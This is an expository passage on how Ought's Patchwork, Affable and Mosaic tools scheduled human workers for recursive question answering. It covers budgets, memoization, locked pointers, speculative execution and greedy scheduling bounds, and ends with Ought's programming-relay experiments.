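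Each visit uses an operation from the budget. If a tree has 1,000 workspaces and only three are stale, a full round uses 1,000 operations, almost all of them on people who look and change nothing. Visiting only the stale ones uses three. If the root question and both of its subquestions are stale, a worker who revises the root first will probably have to revise it again when the new answers arrive, so starting at the bottom usually takes fewer operations. But a scheduler that follows only these rules would never return to a wrong answer that isn't marked stale, so it still needs to use some of the budget on workspaces that appear finished.

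## Patchwork: waiting for answers without a budget

If workspaces stay open, the system has to keep track of which answers are out of date. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for recursive question answering that appeared in spring 2018, avoids this problem by creating a new version of a workspace for every action instead of changing the old one. Patchwork also reuses workers' earlier responses automatically and lets workers pass along answers that don't exist yet. It has no budgets, and its documentation explains why adding them would interfere with reusing responses.

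Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork to work out the foundations for the next version of Mosaic, Ought's web app. Ought had already built an early version of Mosaic but came to doubt that it should have built the app first, because it expected to rewrite large parts of the app once it understood the concepts better. When Ought described both programs in 2018, it had run only informal single-user tests, all with Mosaic. Patchwork is therefore useful mainly because its design makes the rules explicit.

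### One action at a time

The user sees one workspace at a time, with its question, a scratchpad for notes and the subquestions so far. The answers to the subquestions start as locked pointers, which she can pass on but not read. She has four actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ask | Sends a subquestion to another workspace |
| Scratch | Replaces the notes on the scratchpad |
| Unlock | Opens a pointer so that its contents are visible |
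| Reply | Answers the workspace's question |

Suppose a worker with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" asks for 300 × 5019. This creates two new items of work. One is the next version of her workspace, which now lists the subquestion and a locked pointer to its answer. The other is a new workspace for 300 × 5019. Each new version links to the previous one, so a later worker can reconstruct most of what happened, but not which pointers earlier workers opened.

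Patchwork's scheduler chooses the next workspace and worker, and decides when to carry out each action. The worker can change after every action, so someone other than the person who asked about 300 × 5019 may continue the work. Ought had already preferred to hand a paused workspace to a fresh worker. Ought (2018) expected an action to take a few minutes at most.

In practice, one person could play all the workers. The code included a rough version of separate user sessions, but Ought doubted it would support a real multi-user app. For example, Ought had not decided what should happen when two users submit the same root question.

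### Passing on unread answers

Suppose a worker wants to know how many people live in the town where the author of a certain novel was born. In Patchwork, she can ask all three subquestions without waiting:

1. She asks "Who wrote this novel?" and receives a locked pointer, #1, to the future answer.
2. She asks "In which town was #1 born?" and receives #2.
3. She asks "How many people live in #2?" and receives #3.
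4. She unlocks #3. The next version of her workspace goes on hold until that answer exists.

The second worker can't find the town until she knows the author, so she unlocks #1, and her workspace goes on hold too. The third worker does the same with #2. The workers still have to answer the three subquestions in order, but the first worker doesn't have to come back between them.

This usually saves only a little time. Say each answer takes 10 minutes to find and each question takes 2 minutes to write. If the worker waits for each answer before writing the next question, she can read the population after 36 minutes. If she writes all three questions at the start, the second and third are ready when the answers they need arrive, and she can read it after 32 minutes. The total labour is 36 minutes either way. The saving is larger if a fresh worker would otherwise have to reread the workspace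 after each answer.

While a workspace is on hold, the person working in it can move on to something else, so the pause wastes nobody's time as long as the scheduler has other work.

Labour savings depend on when work on a subquestion begins. Ought calls Patchwork lazy because workers wait only when they unlock an answer that isn't ready. Ought's taxonomy includes a stronger kind of laziness, in which the system delays work on a subquestion until someone needs the answer and then produces only as much detail as that person needs.

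If each of the five ways of estimating how many dimes fill a bathtub takes 15 minutes, doing all of them takes 75 minutes of labour. Under the stronger rule, a worker could unlock two results, see that they agree and reply, which saves 45 minutes of labour. But if she unlocks the second only after reading the first, she waits 30 minutes, whereas five people starting at once would have had all five results in 15. This kind of laziness therefore saves labour but takes longer. If she needs all five results to take an average, it saves no labour.

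Unread answers also go unchecked. If someone names the wrong author, the worker who asked might have caught the mistake had she seen the name. But she sees only a population figure, which looks just as plausible for the wrong town.

### Stored responses and endless loops

Patchwork's scheduler assumes that a worker's action depends only on what she can see. If so, memoization means that a person needs to see each distinct workspace only once.

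Locked pointers make matches much more common. A worker asked for the length of list #1 can decide what to do without opening the list, so her response applies to any list. Ought points out that the stored actions from two workspaces, one for an empty list and one for a non-empty list, are enough to capture the whole procedure's structure. The system can then repeat the counting steps for a list of 1,000 items without asking a worker how to count.

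Treating all workers as identical is only roughly accurate for people. Ought acknowledged that the assumption was "obviously false", but it made the problem simpler. Under this assumption, the first person to see a common workspace settles the response for everyone, and the system repeats any mistake she makes wherever that workspace appears.

A stored response can also recreate its own workspace. Suppose the first worker sees "What is 351 × 5019?" with an empty scratchpad and no subquestions, and she asks the same question as a subquestion. The new workspace is identical to hers, so the scheduler repeats her action, which creates another identical workspace, and so on. This is the tower of Hughs again, but now the computer builds all of it, at computer speed, from a single human action. If one worker rewords the question and another changes it back, the system can alternate between their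 two stored responses forever.

Patchwork explicitly checks for such loops. This kind of check needs care because a useful procedure can look like a loop. To count a list recursively, workers ask for "the length of list #1" at every level, but the list that #1 points to gets shorter each time. A check that compared only the visible text would stop the count at the second level.

Other endless procedures never repeat a workspace. Suppose workers are looking for a whole number whose square is 2. The first tests 1 and asks a second to continue from 2, the second asks a third to continue from 3, and so on. Every workspace contains a new number, so checking for exact repeats doesn't detect the problem.

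Ought says that strictly decreasing budgets would make the loop check unnecessary. If the first worker has 100 operations, a copy of her question can have at most 99, so the two workspaces differ and the stored response doesn't apply. The search for a square root of 2 would also stop when its budget ran out.

### Why budgets interfere with reuse

The difference in budget that breaks the loop also stops the system from matching workspaces it should treat as the same. For example, two workspaces may contain the same question about the length of a list, one with a budget of 870 operations and the other with 1,130. The right first step is the same in both, but because the budget is part of the workspace, the system treats them as different and asks a person twice.

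The problem is especially severe for the counting procedure because the budget shrinks at each level. Counting a list of 80 items at ten operations per item uses about 800 of the 870 operations in the budget. Each of the 80 levels has a different amount left, so a response stored at one level can't be reused at another, and people have to do the same few steps 80 times.

Some differences in budget should still prevent reuse. Suppose the only good plan for a harder question in both workspaces takes 1,000 operations. The worker with 1,130 can carry it out, but the worker with 870 can't. A good remedy would let the workers share the steps for counting a list but keep the system from copying the 1,000-operation plan into the workspace with the smaller budget. Ought lists three possible remedies.

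#### Rounding the budget

The system could show each budget rounded to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano did in some of his implementations. Both workers then see 1,000, so they share the counting steps. A budget of up to a billion operations can appear as only ten different numbers, from 1 to 1 billion, which makes matches far more likely.

But if the worker with 1,130 operations sees "1,000" and starts the plan that needs many operations, the system will repeat her choice in the other workspace, where the operations run out at 870. Workers could assume that "1,000" might mean as little as 550, the lowest whole number that rounds to it by ordinary distance, but then the worker with 1,130 would reject a plan she has enough operations to finish. Workers would also do better to grant shares of the budget than fixed amounts, because a grant of 900 operations is possible in only one workspace,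 while a grant of half the budget is possible in both.

Rounding also makes loops possible again. If a worker forwards her question with nearly all of her 1,130 operations, the copy still shows a budget of 1,000, and the system can repeat her response for hundreds of levels before the displayed number changes. The loop still ends, because the real budget keeps falling.

#### Hiding the budget behind a pointer

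The second remedy is to show a locked pointer, #b, in place of the number. The two workspaces now look the same, so they share the counting steps. A worker considering the plan that needs more work can ask "Is #b at least 1,000?" The answer is yes for 1,130 and no for 870. Once she unlocks the answer, the two workspaces differ and the system stops copying responses between them.

This handles both cases if the worker thinks to ask and words the question well. Ought's own example, "What is the nearest power of 10 for budget #b", would get the answer 1,000 in both cases and bring back the problem with rounding. Each question about the budget also uses some of it, which matters more to a worker with 8 operations left than to one with 870. If a worker unlocks the number itself, her later actions will apply only to workspaces with exactly the same budget.

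#### Predicting the response

The third option is to replace exact matching with a program that predicts what a person would do. It might learn that 870 and 1,130 are close enough for counting a list but not for choosing the expensive plan. It could also recognise two wordings of the same question, which exact matching can't do.

However, small errors add up when one prediction leads to the next. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a sequence of 100 is entirely right only about 37% of the time. Ought therefore wanted algorithms that could detect when to leave a decision to a person. It had studied this problem in a separate project on predicting people's considered judgments. It found it hard to make any useful predictions with the data it had collected, and the project took about 400 hours of one researcher's time for what Ought called "relatively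 little scientific gain". With the methods of 2018, a hidden budget looks like the safer choice.

### Budgets based on the value of an answer

The documentation also suggests reconsidering budgets based on value of information, a measure of how much an answer would improve a decision. In a simple case,

value of an answer = chance that it changes the decision × average gain when it does

Suppose a worker has to recommend one of two laptops and currently prefers the first. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the answer to a question about battery life will change her mind, and that switching would then be worth $50 to the buyer. The answer is therefore worth $10 on average. If an operation costs 50 cents, she should grant at most 20 operations, however difficult the question is. Unlike a budget based on difficulty, this limit gives her a reason to drop hard questions with unimportant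 answers.

The value of an answer is less helpful for dividing a fixed budget. The multiplication fails if either 300 × 5019 or 50 × 5019 is missing, so each answer is worth as much as the final result. Giving each subquestion a budget equal to its full value would therefore allocate twice what the final result is worth. A forwarded question is worth exactly as much as the original, so a rule based only on value would let Hugh forward his question forever. The system would still need a limit on the total budget and a deduction for each question asked.

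The worker also needs to know what the answer is for. A worker who sees only "How long does this battery last?" can't tell whether the buyer works on trains or next to a socket. Whoever asks the question would have to estimate the answer's value and include the estimate, and estimating it also takes effort.

### Failed answers and guesses

Locked pointers cause trouble when an answer never arrives. The subquestion may make no sense, or, in a system with budgets, the workers below it may run out. By then, someone may have passed the missing answer into another question. Ought gives the example "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" The person who receives this can only reply that she can't answer either. If someone passes her reply unread into a third question, the failure spreads further before anyone who could fix it notices.

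Ought proposed giving each subquestion two continuations, one for success and one for failure. The system would start with the more likely one. If that guess turned out to be wrong, it would discard any work that depended on it and switch to the other. Computer processors do something similar when they guess which branch of a program will run next.

The general method is speculative execution, which means starting work from a guess before the real answer is ready. A system could guess the form of a reply, such as "The answer is #1", and leave the content for later. It could also guess the content of a pointer. Patchwork did neither, but programmers already had tools for speculation. *Introducing Speculation* (Kmett, 2010) presented a library for the programming language Haskell that applies a function to a guess while the computer is still working out the true input.

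Suppose a subquestion takes 20 minutes and the follow-up, which needs its answer, takes 15. Two people are available, and making and checking a guess takes no time.

| | Time until the follow-up is done | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| No guess | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Correct guess | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Wrong guess | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |

A correct guess saves time but no labour, because somebody still has to answer the subquestion to confirm it. A wrong guess saves no time and wastes 15 minutes of work. If guesses are right 80% of the time, jobs finish 12 minutes sooner on average but take 3 more minutes of labour. At 20%, they finish 3 minutes sooner and take 12 more minutes of labour. The documentation for the Hackage library *speculation* adds that a guess saves no work unless it is easier to obtain than the answer.

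In a tree, a wrong guess can waste far more than one workspace. If the follow-up has already split into five questions, and each of those into five more, the system has to discard 31 workspaces, or nearly eight hours of labour at 15 minutes each. Memoization may recover some of this work, because responses from the discarded branch remain available if the same workspaces come up again. The budget would still have to count the discarded work, or the system could do unlimited work on guesses.

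An attempt may also fail because its budget was too small. Patchwork's workspaces never change, so nobody can add operations to an old one. The asker has to send a new question, which can include a pointer to the earlier attempt so that the next workers can reuse parts of it. Ought thought this was less convenient than editing a workspace and was willing to reconsider its rule against edits if it couldn't imitate editing well. Memoization could repeat many of the earlier steps automatically, but only if the system hides or rounds the budgets, since the second attempt starts with a different budget.

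### Affable and scheduling by asking

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) introduced Affable, a successor to Patchwork that Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell. It looks much like Patchwork to the user, but it treats people's stored responses as a program that they write bit by bit as questions come up. Users can export these responses as fairly readable code. Affable also keeps all its records in a database that other programs can read, which Ought expected to help with diagnosing problems and adding later features such as distillation.

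Elkins used Affable to test how much stored responses could automate. He chose the lambda calculus, a very small programming language in which everything is a function but which can express any computation. He answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two short expressions, using a standard evaluation method to break it into subquestions. The stored responses were then enough to evaluate every other expression automatically, which Elkins confirmed by reading them as code.

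This is strong evidence that a finite number of human actions can automate any procedure people know how to write down. It is little evidence about questions for which nobody has such a procedure, such as why a character in a novel did something. The automated expressions also included infinite loops. A correct evaluation of an infinite loop never finishes, and checking the stored responses for errors wouldn't help, because they contain no errors.

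At the end of 2018, Mosaic had time budgets but no automation, so its users had no stored responses to reuse. Ought therefore had not yet had to solve the conflict between budgets and memoization for a group of people.

Ought also wanted the question-answering system to do its own scheduling. Workers would answer a question such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" like any other. The question could include a pointer to the whole tree, so several workers could each examine a part of it. Ought thought this was the most natural approach in the long run and a good test of whether the system could reason about its own work.

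Questions about scheduling take labour and need scheduling themselves. If three people each spend five minutes choosing a 15-minute task, half the labour goes into the choice, and a simple fixed program would still have to decide when those three people work. The approach makes more sense for rare decisions with large consequences, such as which half of a tree to abandon, than for every visit to a workspace.

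At the end of 2018, Ought had notes on scheduling that it had not prepared for publication. Its goals for the first half of 2019 included one prototype that would combine scheduling by asking with lazy evaluation, speculative execution, distillation and tools for inspecting past work. In its next update, Ought reported that it had done "parts" of this but did not say which. In the same period, its contractors were building better scheduling algorithms to match Mosaic's participants with work.

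## Mosaic: time budgets and automated scheduling of human workers

Mosaic did not support multiple users until the second half of 2018. The first version, by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, could not distribute work among users, so in July Ought (2018) planned to have a human manager assign workspaces to about five participants. The results would show how much harder it is to split a question when each person sees only a piece of it.

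According to Ought's *Foundations*, which describes the project at the end of that year, the manager's job was harder than expected. The pace of Mosaic's later sessions suggests why. These sessions had seven to ten participants, who usually got 90 seconds per workspace. With eight people, somebody finishes every 11 seconds on average. In that time the manager has to find a ready workspace, check that nobody else is in it, and remember which of several trees has fallen behind.

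Zak Miller, a contractor, replaced the manager with a program that keeps two people from working in the same workspace at once, spreads the work evenly over the root questions, and has subquestions resolved before their parents. With this scheduler, Ought could run experiments with groups. Miller also added time budgets.

### Minutes as a budget

Suppose a family wants to know which of three flats to rent. The root worker asks for a report on each flat. Three workers receive these questions, and each asks separate subquestions about the rent, the journey to work and the local schools. This makes a tree of 13 workspaces: the root, three children and nine leaves. A leaf takes 15 minutes to answer. In each of the other four workspaces, the worker spends 5 minutes writing the subquestions and 10 combining the answers.

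In Mosaic, each workspace has a time budget. The budget runs down while a user works there, and she can pass some of it on when she asks a subquestion. The root question about the flats needs 195 minutes. The root worker keeps 15 and gives 60 to each report. Each report's writer keeps 15 of those and gives 15 to each leaf.

The rule resembles Christiano's, with minutes in place of operations, but it doesn't need to deduct anything extra for asking a question, because reading and typing already take time. If every workspace takes someone at least 30 seconds, a budget of 195 minutes allows at most 390 workspaces. This limit would not hold if the program could replay stored responses, which use nobody's time, but Mosaic had no automation in 2018.

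A budget in minutes also limits the damage when a worker opens a workspace and stops responding, provided the clock runs the whole time she has it open. Her idle time then uses up the workspace's budget.

The drawback is that different people get different amounts of work done in a minute. If a workspace has 90 seconds, someone who reads the question and notes in 30 seconds has a minute left to think, while a slower reader who needs 70 has only 20 seconds. An asker who doesn't know which of them will receive her subquestion has to guess how much time to give it.

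The participants also had not settled what to do with leftover time. Suppose a report on one flat is ready after 40 of its 60 minutes. The worker could return the other 20 minutes, which the root worker might use for a follow-up question, or spend them rechecking the train times. Ought collected proposed norms for this, but participants did not yet follow them consistently. Returned time is most useful while the asker can still ask something, so it matters less when she has sent out all her questions together and expects to combine the answers as soon as they arrive.

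### Limits on reading and writing

Mosaic can also limit the number of characters that enter and leave a workspace (Ought's example is 400 in and out). This forces people to split a question without making them hurry. After its first sessions, Ought was more optimistic about these limits than about 90-second budgets.

This kind of bandwidth limit bounds the branching factor. "What is 351 × 5019?" has 19 characters, so a worker with 400 characters can ask it at most 21 times. Like any limit on branching alone, it doesn't bound the depth, because Hugh needs only 19 characters to forward the question. It also doesn't bound the labour, since a worker can spend hours choosing her 400 characters. The limit controls how much of the problem any one person can see, but the system still needs a budget or a depth limit to ensure that the tree ends.

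Miller's last addition, by contrast, lets some users act as "oracles", with unlimited budgets and all the background information. Oracles directly answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and leave the rest to ordinary participants. If an oracle reports on two of the three flats, the ordinary participants have 75 minutes of work instead of 195. This makes sense in an experiment, where the organisers already have the source material and someone who can read it. It would not help with a question too large for any one person, which is the kind the method is meant for.

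### How much extra workers help

The total work in the flat tree is 195 minutes, which is how long one person would take alone. The critical path is 45 minutes: 5 to write the root's subquestions, 5 to write a child's subquestions, 15 for a leaf, 10 to combine a report and 10 to combine the final answer.

With three workers who each ask all their subquestions at once, the job takes 75 minutes. One person writes the root's subquestions while the other two wait. All three then write subquestions about one flat each, finishing at minute 10. The nine leaves take three rounds of 15 minutes and the reports take another 10, so the answers to the root's subquestions are ready at minute 65. One person then combines them while the other two wait.

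| Workers | Shortest time to finish | Total idle time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 2 | 105 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 75 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 8 | 60 minutes | 285 minutes |
| 9 | 45 minutes | 210 minutes |

The fourth worker saves no time, because nine leaves still need three rounds. The fifth reduces the rounds to two, and there is no further gain until the ninth, when all the leaves can be answered at once. A tenth would have nothing to do. If the family pays people for the whole time they are on hand, the fastest schedule costs 405 minutes of wages for 195 minutes of work.

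All of this depends on people asking several questions at once. If every asker waits for each answer before asking the next question, only one person in the tree works at a time, and the job takes 195 minutes whether there are nine workers or ninety.

Not everyone has to ask in parallel, though. If the root worker requests all three reports together but the people writing them ask one question at a time, each report takes 5 + 45 + 10 = 60 minutes, and three workers still finish in 75 minutes. If the root worker asks one at a time and the others ask in parallel, each report takes only 30 minutes, but the total is 105. With so few workers, parallel questions are most useful near the root, where each one starts a large block of work.

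### What a waiting worker does

These times assume that workers can work on something else while they wait for an answer. Ought's H has 15 minutes in all, so it also matters whether waiting counts toward her limit. In the flat tree, the root worker needs all 15 minutes for her own work, so if waiting counted, the people below her would have no time to answer.

Even much faster workers would run out of time. Suppose everyone needs only one minute to split a question and two to combine the answers. A root worker with 15 minutes can then leave 12 for the level below, which can leave 9 for the next, then 6, then 3. Adding workers would not make the tree deeper. If people also ask one question at a time, all the work in the tree has to fit into the same 15 minutes, so the tree has no more working time than the root worker would have alone.

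Mosaic's budgets avoid this because they count only the time people spend working. The system still has to decide what happens to a paused workspace, and the flat tree provides a test of Ought's three answers.

#### Pause the clock and keep the worker

With nine workers, the root worker writes her subquestions by minute 5 and receives the reports at minute 35. She officially has 15 minutes, but she can think about the flats for all 45.

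If waiting workers may not take other work, the tree can also deadlock. Suppose there are three workers. One asks for the reports and waits. The other two each start a report, write their subquestions and wait. Six leaves are ready and the third report hasn't been started, but nobody is free to work on them, so the job never finishes. Keeping one worker free for the leaves would prevent this, but the tree would then take at least 185 minutes, barely faster than one person working alone. Letting waiting workers answer leaves would bring the time back down to 75 minutes, but the person writing a report would then have seen other parts of the tree, and she may have forgotten her own plan by the time the answers arrive.

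#### Hand the workspace to someone else

Ought preferred this solution. *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, a 1999 paper on parallel computing by Blumofe and Leiserson, describes processors that work the same way. When a piece of a program has to wait, it goes back into a shared pool and the processor takes another piece.

If it takes a person 3 minutes to reread the workspace, the four handovers in the flat tree add 12 minutes of labour, for a total of 207, and lengthen the critical path from 45 minutes to 51. If people ask one question at a time and a new person takes over after every answer, there are 12 handovers and the total rises to 231 minutes. Rereading adds a fairly small share of the time here because the pieces of work are long. In a 90-second workspace, 30 seconds of rereading would take a third of the budget.

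The handover also loses whatever the first worker didn't write down. She may have asked about schools because the family mentioned a child with asthma, and she may have wanted to know about air quality too. Her successor sees the three answers but doesn't know about the asthma. The first worker can guard against this by writing better notes, but that takes more of her time.

#### Write the combining rule in advance

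After writing her subquestions, the root worker could write a rule for combining the answers without waiting for them to arrive, such as "choose the cheapest flat that is less than 40 minutes from work". A computer applies the rule when the answers arrive. If a rule takes 5 minutes to write, instead of the 10 it takes a person to combine the answers, the total work falls to 175 minutes. With enough people, the tree can finish in 25 minutes, because some workers write the rules while others answer the leaves.

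In the multiplication example from Ought's taxonomy, this works because "add the results" needs no judgment. It fails if one of the answers is "the landlord has withdrawn this flat and offers the one upstairs". A person would ask about the flat upstairs, but the program can do so only if its author foresaw the case. Ought describes the restriction with the programming term "tail-recursive", which here means that a worker's last step is to hand on the job, and she never gets it back to reconsider.

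### The greedy bound

A scheduler doesn't know how a tree will grow, but a simple rule keeps it close to the best possible finishing time. A greedy scheduler never leaves a worker idle while a piece of work is ready. Write T₁ for the total work, T∞ for the critical path and P for the number of workers. Blumofe and Leiserson give this limit on the time T_P that any greedy schedule takes:

T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞

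They credit the result to early work by Richard Brent and Ronald Graham. No schedule can take less than T∞, or less than T₁/P, because P workers do at most P minutes of work in a minute. A greedy schedule takes at most the sum of these two limits, so it takes at most twice the best possible time. For three workers on the flat tree, the upper bound is 65 + 45 = 110 minutes, and the schedule above takes 75.

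*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) compares two schedules for the same tasks. It does not state the formula in this form, but its proof contains the reason for it. The argument starts with the piece of work that finishes last and goes back to the latest moment before it started when somebody was idle. The piece can't have been ready then, or the idle worker would have taken it, so someone must have been working on another piece that had to come first. The same argument applies to that piece, and so on back to the start.

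This gives a chain of pieces, each of which had to wait for the one before. Whenever anybody was idle, somebody else was working on the chain. The chain is at most T∞ long, and at most P − 1 people can be idle while one is working, so the total idle time is at most (P − 1)T∞. Working time and idle time together make up P × T_P, and therefore

T_P ≤ T₁/P + (1 − 1/P)T∞

This is slightly tighter than the usual form. It gives 95 minutes for three workers.

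Blumofe and Leiserson call the ratio T₁/T∞ the parallelism of a computation. In the flat tree it is 195/45, or about 4.3. Adding workers beyond this number mainly adds idle time, as the table shows.

Graham showed that a greedy schedule, in which workers take tasks from a fixed list, can take longer when more workers join, when the tasks get shorter or when fewer tasks depend on one another. Suppose the list has a 3-minute task first, then three 2-minute tasks, four 4-minute tasks and a 9-minute task. The 9-minute task can start only after the 3-minute task is finished, and the 4-minute tasks can start only after the third 2-minute task is finished. There are no other dependencies.

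Three workers finish in 12 minutes. The 9-minute task becomes ready at minute 3, one minute before the 4-minute tasks, so the free worker takes it. With a fourth worker, the 4-minute tasks are ready at minute 2. They are higher on the list, so all four workers take them first. The 9-minute task can't start until minute 6, and the job takes 15 minutes.

Graham proved that going from n workers to n′ can multiply the finishing time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, which is 1.5 in this example. Starting whichever ready task has the longest chain of work after it would have avoided the delay here, but he found that this rule hardly improves the worst-case guarantee. The scheduler would also need to know how long each chain will be, which nobody can predict for subquestions that people have not yet written.

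### Waiting for someone to start

The greedy bound assumes that a free worker takes a ready task immediately, but people have to notice the task, open it and decide to do it. If every piece of work in the flat tree waits 10 minutes before anyone picks it up, the five pieces on the critical path raise the fastest possible time from 45 minutes to 95. The labour is still 195 minutes, but more than half of the elapsed time is spent waiting for someone to start the next piece on that path.

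Asking one question at a time makes this much worse. If a new person has to pick up the workspace after each answer, the root and the three reports need four pickups each, and the nine leaves need one each. These 25 pickups add 250 minutes, so the tree takes 445 minutes instead of 195.

Making the pieces smaller doesn't help, because the delay before a worker picks up each one stays the same. If every piece took 90 seconds, the critical path would contain 7.5 minutes of work and 50 minutes of waiting. Each extra level of subquestions adds two pickups to the path, one to split a question and one to combine its answers.

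Ought kept these delays short by having everyone online for the same hour. It later let a tree run over a longer period, but after more than two months the tree was still unfinished, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019). The 22 participants had received fewer than 200 assignments in total. Even at half an hour per assignment, that averages under five hours of work per person, so most of the two months was probably spent waiting.

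Researchers who study paid crowds often measure time in rounds. In the model Lee et al. (2017) describe, all workers return their answers within a set period, such as 30 minutes, and a requester can ask many questions in the same round. The flat tree would take five rounds, or two and a half hours, however many leaves it had. The model makes clear how much time depth adds, but it assumes that every worker answers before the round ends.

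On a real platform, some tasks wait far longer than others. Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2016) found in *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems* that workers on Mechanical Turk complete most of a large batch quickly, while the last few tasks take much longer. A requester who wants a thousand labelled photographs can start using the first 990, but in a tree, everything above the last answer has to wait for it. If eight leaves start on time and the ninth waits an extra hour, the family gets its answer after 105 minutes instead of 45.

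The same study found that large batches account for most of the work completed on the platform, perhaps because workers prefer to learn one kind of task and repeat it. This is a problem for trees, where the most urgent task is often unique. For example, only one person can put together the final answer about the flats, and a worker looking for a hundred similar tasks will pass over that one.

Difallah and colleagues dealt with this by putting different kinds of task into one large bundle. Workers sign up for the bundle, and a scheduler gives the next free worker whatever task is at the front of the queue. Workers can still decline a task or leave. In experiments with real crowds, this kind of scheduling reduced the time that batches took. Mosaic's scheduler does much the same for a small group that has agreed to be there. This makes the long waits easier to avoid but limits how many people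 are available.

### Several root questions at once

Mosaic's sessions usually had several root questions, and the scheduler spread work evenly among them. Suppose three workers are choosing flats for two families, each with a tree of 13 workspaces. If they finish one tree before starting the other, one family gets its answer after 75 minutes and the other after 150. If they split their time equally between the trees, both families can have answers after 135 minutes, because a worker who would be idle in one tree can work in the other.

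Equal sharing therefore finishes the whole job sooner, but the average family's answer takes longer, 135 minutes instead of 112.5. It is also riskier when time is short, because if the session ends after two hours, neither family has an answer, whereas one would under the first schedule. In Ought's hour-long sessions, participants solved only a few of the problems they attempted. Ought attributed this to the overhead of splitting questions, but sharing the time equally probably contributed.

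Difallah and colleagues describe the same choice for paid crowds. Finishing one batch at a time completes that batch as quickly as possible, but a small batch can have to wait for a large one. Taking tasks from each batch in turn lets every batch make progress, but it slows workers down because they have to keep switching between instructions and subjects.

Switching between trees has an advantage when workers are meant to be isolated. Someone who has just written subquestions about a flat knows what the answers are for. If there is only one tree, she may have to answer one of those subquestions herself. With a second tree, the scheduler can give her a question from that tree and send the subquestions she wrote to someone who doesn't know the context.

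### Depth-first and parallel order

When one person works through the flat tree in depth-first order, she has at most three workspaces open: the root, one report and one leaf. If everyone asks in parallel, all 13 are open by minute 10. In the larger tree from the introduction, with five subquestions per workspace and six levels below the root, depth-first order keeps at most 7 workspaces open at once, while asking in parallel can open as many as 19,531.

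A computer has to keep every unfinished piece in memory. Similarly, every open workspace has notes that someone must later reread. Open workspaces are also of little use if the work stops early. Suppose one person has 100 minutes for the flats. In depth-first order, she finishes the first report after about an hour and is well into the second when time runs out. If she instead writes all the subquestions before answering any leaves, she has answered five of the nine leaves by then and has no report on any flat.

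Blumofe and Leiserson found a way to use several workers without opening the whole tree. When a worker creates a subquestion, it puts the parent back in the shared pool and starts on the subquestion. A free worker can then take the parent from the pool and create the next subquestion. With three workers on the flat tree, the first asks about one flat and moves to that report. The second takes over the root and does the same for another flat, and the third does the same for a third. Each then works through its flat in depth-first order. They finish in 75 minutes, the shortest possible time for three workers, and never have more than seven workspaces open.

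In general, this rule needs at most P times as much space as a single worker would, because someone is always working at the bottom of every open branch. But the rule often has the same worker ask a subquestion and answer it, and Ought's workers are isolated, so they would have to swap places and reread each other's notes. The space guarantee also requires every subquestion to have all its inputs before anyone starts on it. Patchwork's locked pointers break this condition, because someone can receive a question about "the town where #1 was born" before anybody has found #1.

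As in the bathtub example, waiting for an answer can also save work. Suppose the family will take any suitable flat, and each of the three has an even chance of being suitable. If the root worker asks about one flat at a time, she needs 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 reports on average. If she asks for all three at once, she pays for three. Counting her own work as 15 minutes in every case, the averages are:

| How people ask | Workers needed | Average labour | Average time |
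|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks one question at a time | 1 | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| The root worker asks one at a time, the others in parallel | 3 | 120 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| Everyone asks in parallel | 9 | 195 minutes | 45 minutes |

The mixed schedule takes no more labour than the slowest one and little more than half the time. It works because any report may make the others unnecessary, while each report needs all three of its leaves. The last schedule saves another 22.5 minutes but requires 75 more minutes of labour. Cancelling unneeded work wouldn't reduce this extra labour, because all three reports arrive at the same time.

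Lazy evaluation aims for this saving, which the greedy bound doesn't account for. Blumofe and Leiserson take a finished tree and ask how quickly a given number of processors could have worked through it. With people, the order of work changes the tree itself, because someone who has read one answer may ask a better next question or none at all.

If the scheduler strictly applies Mosaic's rule that subquestions come before their parents, the work can't stop early. Once the root worker has asked for three reports, nobody will see her workspace again until all three are ready, even if the first describes a perfect flat. To allow early stopping, she has to ask for only one report and rely on whoever opens the workspace next to decide whether the family needs another.

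## Ought's experiments with tightly limited workers

Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for methods that break reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents a thought experiment with 100 assistants who answer instantly, so it leaves out the labour and waiting involved when real people make up the tree.

In late 2018, Ought ran the first Mosaic sessions, seven one-hour sessions that took about 50 hours of participants' time in total. Nearly all of them used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but it took at least one to two hours when people split it up.

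Ought also tried limits other than Mosaic's 90-second workspaces. In a programming relay, each player had only ten minutes but could see everything earlier players had written. In a later series of experiments called factored evaluation, judges could read only a few hundred characters.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ben Goldhaber ran the relay from September to November 2018. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in an editor, and then a new player took over the document and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website can confirm automatically.

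Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers took part, starting 40 problems and solving four in a total of 48 hours. At the end of 2018, Ought had reported 98 sign-ups, 281 turns and about 47 hours.

The relay took 12 hours of work for each solved problem, while one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. But the comparison is unfair to the relay, because most of those hours went into problems that nobody finished. The 281 turns averaged seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five. Many people working alone would not have finished in that time either.

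The players spread their effort thinly, in part because the software let them start new problems whenever they liked. If a scheduler had put all 281 turns into ten problems, each would have received 28 turns, or more than four and a half hours. This would have better tested whether a long enough relay can solve a problem.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than one person on this kind of problem. They did not run a rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned to divide the work.

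#### Reading what the last player left

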